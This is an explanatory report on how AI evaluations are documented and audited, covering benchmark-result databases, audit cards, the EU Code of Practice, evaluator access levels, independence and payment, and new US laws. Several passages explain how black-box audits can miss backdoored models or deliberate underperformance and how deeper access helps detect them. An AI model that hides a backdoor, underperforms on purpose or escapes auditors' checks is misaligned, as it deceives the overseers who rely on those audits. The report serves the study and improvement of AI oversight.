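For each result, the software shows whether readers have the basic settings needed to rerun the test, how fully the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether other reported scores match it. People can read this in technical detail or as a plain-language summary. By June 2026, the collection held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

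Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark in the collection, which shows how rarely anyone checks a score. Ghosh and colleagues looked at 181 cases in which several organisations had reported comparable scores, and found that the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of them. Three organisations gave GPT-5 scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Some of the disagreements may be false, because the software correctly identified only 77.4% of benchmark names in a check of 200 and so may sometimes have compared scores from different tests.

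Ghosh and colleagues also found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting. The most common omissions were the limit on output length and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's answers are. For the 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider reported, the developers' entries contained none of these settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

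The project's most dramatic figure is that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation it looks for, or 3 of 28 fields. This is poor evidence of how well benchmark creators document their work, because it mostly reflects how many benchmarks the project has described so far. The project had matched descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark is one it has not yet described. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and the rest were 11% complete.

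A similar doubt applies to the missing settings. A blank shows only that the information was not in the sources the software used. EvalEval, the coalition behind the project, says on its website that a blank means "not reported", but the developer may have published the information in a system card that the project had not yet included. The authors say that their collection is not a complete census.

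### Who should fill in the form

Ghosh and colleagues built their system partly because they doubt that people will fill in forms. They argue that checklists take a lot of effort and repeat work already done for model and system cards, and that this kind of documentation has not been widely adopted. This is a serious objection to audit cards, whose checklist has about 70 questions. Staufer and colleagues concede that a card takes time that auditors often lack, especially in small organisations or urgent evaluations.

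The record is more mixed than the objection suggests. Ghosh and colleagues themselves refer to the wide adoption of model cards, which began as a proposal much like the audit card. McCaslin and colleagues cite the reporting checklists that machine learning conferences now require, the best known of which dates from 2019. Researchers have a strong reason to complete those checklists because they want their papers accepted. Nobody currently has similar leverage over a company publishing a system card, so a voluntary form has to be easy to complete.

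McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the work STREAM requires by asking evaluators only to describe what they already do, and by supplying a template. They wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. They hope the template might even save time. Neither they nor Staufer and colleagues measured how long their forms take to complete.

Software can do some of the work. It can copy the model version, settings and scores from the records of a test, probably more reliably than a tired author just before a release. It can also take a description of the benchmark from the original paper. These details cover much of "what" and "how", the two features with the highest average scores of the six in the 2025 survey.

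Software cannot supply facts that nobody has written down. Ghosh and colleagues left out evaluators' decisions, such as commitments made before a test or changes made during it, because these are seldom published. Several of the audit card's headings cover facts that are similarly hard to find. A log may record how many tokens a model used, but not whether the auditors asked for more time and were refused. Only the people involved can explain why the developer chose these auditors, what the contract forbids or what everyone on the team took for granted.

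Evaluation Cards labels each result as coming from the developer, a third party or both together, but it relies on what the contributor reports. Even an accurate label can leave out the most important fact. For example, labeling Epoch AI's test of o3 "third-party" wouldn't show that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

The two approaches therefore complement each other fairly well. Software could fill in the technical fields, leaving the author to write about the auditors, their access, the integrity of the process and its review. This would take much less time than answering 70 questions, and would focus the author's effort on access and integrity, where the 2025 survey found the least information.

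Ghosh and colleagues plan to link their system to audit cards "once such systems are implemented", but as of December 2026 no organisation appears to have published a completed audit card. Some evaluators, such as METR, disclose much of the same information in their own formats. But there is no direct evidence of how long a card takes to fill in, or whether it helps readers judge an evaluation more accurately.

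## What rules say about auditors' access and independence

Developers lose little by leaving a voluntary audit card blank, so what they report may depend on what rules require. Staufer and colleagues checked 21 laws, international statements, standards and company policies against their template. A framework scored 1 on a heading if it required or recommended reporting that information, and 0 if it only called the subject important. Fifteen frameworks scored 1 on what the auditors tested and 13 on how they tested it, but only eight did on integrity and two on access and resources.

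Of the documents surveyed, only the EU's rules and the International AI Safety Report, a non-binding scientific review, asked for any account of auditors' access. None of the six company policies did. The EU's rules were the only law to do so, as the group labelled "regulations" also included a Brazilian bill that had not become law, optional guidance from Singapore and an American executive order no longer in force.

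The EU scored 1 on all nine components, which seems inconsistent with an appendix to the same paper. The score is based on the AI Act and the third draft of its Code of Practice, which developers can choose to follow as one way to comply with the Act. Under the Code, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report on the risks of each new model. According to the appendix, the draft did not require this report to cover conflicts of interest or channels for outside review. The draft did seem to require checks for conflicts, but under the survey's rule, such a requirement scores 0 unless someone has to disclose the result. Another passage in the Act or the draft may justify the point, but the paper doesn't identify one. Without the EU's point, the count for integrity falls to seven.

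### The EU's final Code

The European Commission published the final Code in July 2025. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies to models with "systemic risk", such as the risk of helping someone make a biological weapon or of escaping human control. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, and the chairs who led the drafting assumed 5 to 15 such companies.

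Compulsory outside testing was arguably the most contentious measure during the drafting, according to interface, a European think tank that supported it against growing industry opposition. The final text keeps the measure, with two exceptions. A developer needs no outside evaluator if its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Developers could use this second exception often, because the field has few evaluators.

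Evaluators must receive adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, their access must include the model's internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most tests. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission.

The Model Report must describe the access and resources that internal and external teams received, or the developer can arrange for outside evaluators to give the AI Office this information directly. The report must also explain the choice of evaluator, include any available external reports that confidentiality allows, and state whether outside findings influenced the decision to release. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for the model's safety would no longer hold,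 a requirement close to the audit card's obsolescence criteria.

The Code is weaker on independence. It defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and mentions contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies. But it does not require the developer to show in the Model Report that its evaluator fits this definition. When it explains its choice of evaluator, the developer need only cover qualifications, which are expertise, information security and a promise to protect confidential information. It could do so without mentioning money, so the gap that Staufer and colleagues found in the third draft remains. The definition also leaves open how much paid work amounts to dependence. Unless payments are disclosed, outsiders cannot tell whether an evaluator earns 2% or 80% of its income from a developer.

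Most readers won't see a Model Report. The AI Office receives it almost unredacted, but the developer has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level. It doesn't have to mention what access the evaluators had, so a published audit card would still give the public information that the Code doesn't require developers to publish.

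### Why reporting access is not enough

A rule that auditors must report their access leaves the developer free to grant very little. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An audit card could earn full marks for access by reporting that limit accurately, but this wouldn't give the testers more time. The EU's Code is unusual in requiring developers both to grant adequate access and to report it.

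Casper and other colleagues argued in 2024 against relying on black-box access, and how much access is adequate depends partly on their argument. An auditor who can only send prompts tests a tiny share of the possible inputs, and whether a dangerous ability shows up depends heavily on the auditor's skill at drawing it out. Such an auditor is particularly likely to miss some flaws, such as a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger.

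Deeper access lets auditors run more kinds of tests. If they can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, they can estimate how often it would give a certain answer without asking the same question hundreds of times. If they can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own examples, they can bring out abilities that safety training suppressed and get a better idea of the worst case. With full white-box access, they can also alter the model's internal state while it runs, or search that state for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. More documents don't replace this access. Charnock and colleagues point out that even an auditor who has the entire training dataset may find a backdoor very hard to detect from the outside.

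The argument gives strong reason to doubt an audit that found no problems. It gives less reason to doubt one that found some, because a model that explains how to make a weapon in answer to an ordinary prompt has shown that it can. The evidence for white-box methods also comes largely from models whose weights anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried full white-box access on a closed commercial model.

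Developers have reasonable grounds to be cautious about giving evaluators access. Researchers have used output probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and an evaluator given a version of the model that never refuses requests could misuse it or let it leak. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising evaluators takes staff time. A month of testing can delay a release, or end with a report on a version the developer has since changed.

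Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. Auditors can run many white-box tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on the developer's premises, as auditors in other industries do. Their view seems right for the intermediate forms of access, some of which companies have already granted, but less certain for the deepest forms, because some of the privacy technology they mention is still slow or awkward to use with large models.

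### Access levels

The Code calls for "appropriate" access, defined by reference to best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues turn these three standards into three access levels, each including everything in the previous one.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Model access | Black-box: prompts and answers, the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training, filters on or off | Grey-box: fine-tuning, output probabilities, the filters' responses | White-box: internal states, training signals, the filters themselves |
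| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Tool settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Releases that depend on the test results |

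These levels could make the access entries on different cards comparable. The term "black-box access" on its own covers both using a finished product as a customer would and spending weeks testing an unreleased model that never refuses requests. A card's author who uses the levels has to specify which kind of access the auditors had.

The entry should grade model access, information and time separately, because developers often grant more of one than another. For example, METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 and could query the model and read its reasoning. That would count as AL1 for the type of model access but below AL1 for time. The tests of Sonnet 4.5 would fall even further below AL1 for time. A single grade would either hide the short deadline or make the model access look worse than it was. The author should still list the specific tools, because an auditor may have only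 some of the tools in a level.

The levels are a proposal that the AI Office has not adopted in the Code. Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the Code's minimum, but warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply. The Code's introduction suggests a higher standard, under which appropriate measures will often be at least state of the art unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. On that reading, many of the most advanced models would need AL2, which Charnock and colleagues consider "clearly within reach". They also treat 20 business days as a requirement, although the Code gives it as an example. A card that cites a level should therefore present it as a description of the audit, not as proof of compliance.

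### Independence and who pays

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a similar scale for how much confidence an audit deserves in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Unlike the audit card, they use "audit" only for outside verification, but their audits would cover more, examining a company's security and decision-making as well as its models.

Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation, and at the fourth they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all advanced developers, with the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.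 They say the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

On independence, they would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they would standardize contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditing firms would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The financial disclosures would supply much of the integrity section of an audit card. The contract terms and cooling-off period go further because they would remove some conflicts instead of only reporting them.

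Cooling-off periods would shrink the pool of qualified evaluators by keeping former employees out for a time. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe that pool as small and closely tied to the developers, with shared social circles and similar ideas about which risks matter. Cooling-off periods would do little about these shared ideas, and statements of financial interests would not reveal them.

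Payment is a more direct problem. Kalkar and colleagues observe that a developer usually invites or hires the outside evaluator, and controls the terms in both cases. They want evaluators to be financially independent of the companies they assess without burdening taxpayers, and their plan includes a common fund with its own administrator. If a company disputed a finding, the administrator would choose another qualified evaluator to review it, and a protected reserve in the fund would pay for the review.

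An arrangement like this would reduce the worry that an auditor will lose its next contract over a harsh report, as long as companies could not influence the administrator. It would not help an auditor that depends on the developer's goodwill for access. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. This could give them much deeper access than a short test through an interface, but more access can come with less independence when the same company controls both. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over what the evaluators may publish have already arisen.

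In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found a related problem among governments. Kenyan researchers designed tests on fraud and phishing for a 2025 joint exercise by national AI institutes, but the records do not show them running any models. Adan and colleagues argue that evaluators are independent only if they can choose what to test, publish freely and keep working without depending on whoever supplies the models and computers. The audit card's checklist covers payment and contracts, but not who could cut off the auditors' access. An author could usefully add that to the integrity section.

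### New rules in the United States

American states have begun to write some of these ideas into law. Illinois passed an act in July 2026 that requires large developers to undergo annual outside audits of catastrophic risk, starting in 2028. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. A California law passed in September lets evaluators earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers do not have to use designated evaluators. A bill introduced in Congress in July would require assessments every six months by evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce.

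In May, Connecticut set up a voluntary pilot in which the state can select up to five evaluators to assess AI systems against its own risk standards. Companies they verify can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Virginia has only ordered a study of whether such evaluators would be useful. Of these state laws, only the one in Illinois makes an audit compulsory. Kalkar and colleagues' overview of the laws and bills lists requirements that auditors be independent, but none that developers grant them a particular level of access. A developer could still show a financially independent auditor very little, so the access entry on an audit card would still matter under such laws.

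### Who checks the card

All of this depends on auditors and developers telling the truth. An auditor could describe a rushed test as thorough, or leave out a consulting contract, and a reader of the card couldn't tell. Staufer and colleagues accept that verification is difficult, but reply that fraud is not unique to AI, that other fields deal with it through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action, and that explicit disclosure is a first step towards the same kind of accountability.

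The reply is partly right, because a specific false statement, such as "the auditors had no financial ties to the developer", is easier to disprove and punish than an omission. But formal scrutiny and legal action need institutions that are only starting to appear for AI audits. One draft of a federal bill would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct, which would weaken the threat of legal action against careless evaluators.

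The auditing proposals answer part of the objection. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check developers' claims against confidential evidence, which is much better than relying on the developer's word, as outsiders often must now. When METR tested one of OpenAI's models, for example, the company assured METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. However, nobody can yet provide two of the levels of assurance, including the one that could rule out deception.

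To check the auditors themselves, Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues would give a similar body the full report behind each public statement. They would also have evaluators record their plan before testing, log every request for access, and report what they could not assess because information was missing. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid finding, so a developer could not get a clean result by withholding documents. If an independent body held those records, it could compare them line by line with the access section of a card.

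Some checks don't require a new institution. The developer and the auditor can each publish how long the test lasted, which version the auditors used and who approved the text, and readers can compare the two accounts. This would catch mistakes and one-sided exaggeration, but not a false account that both parties had agreed on.
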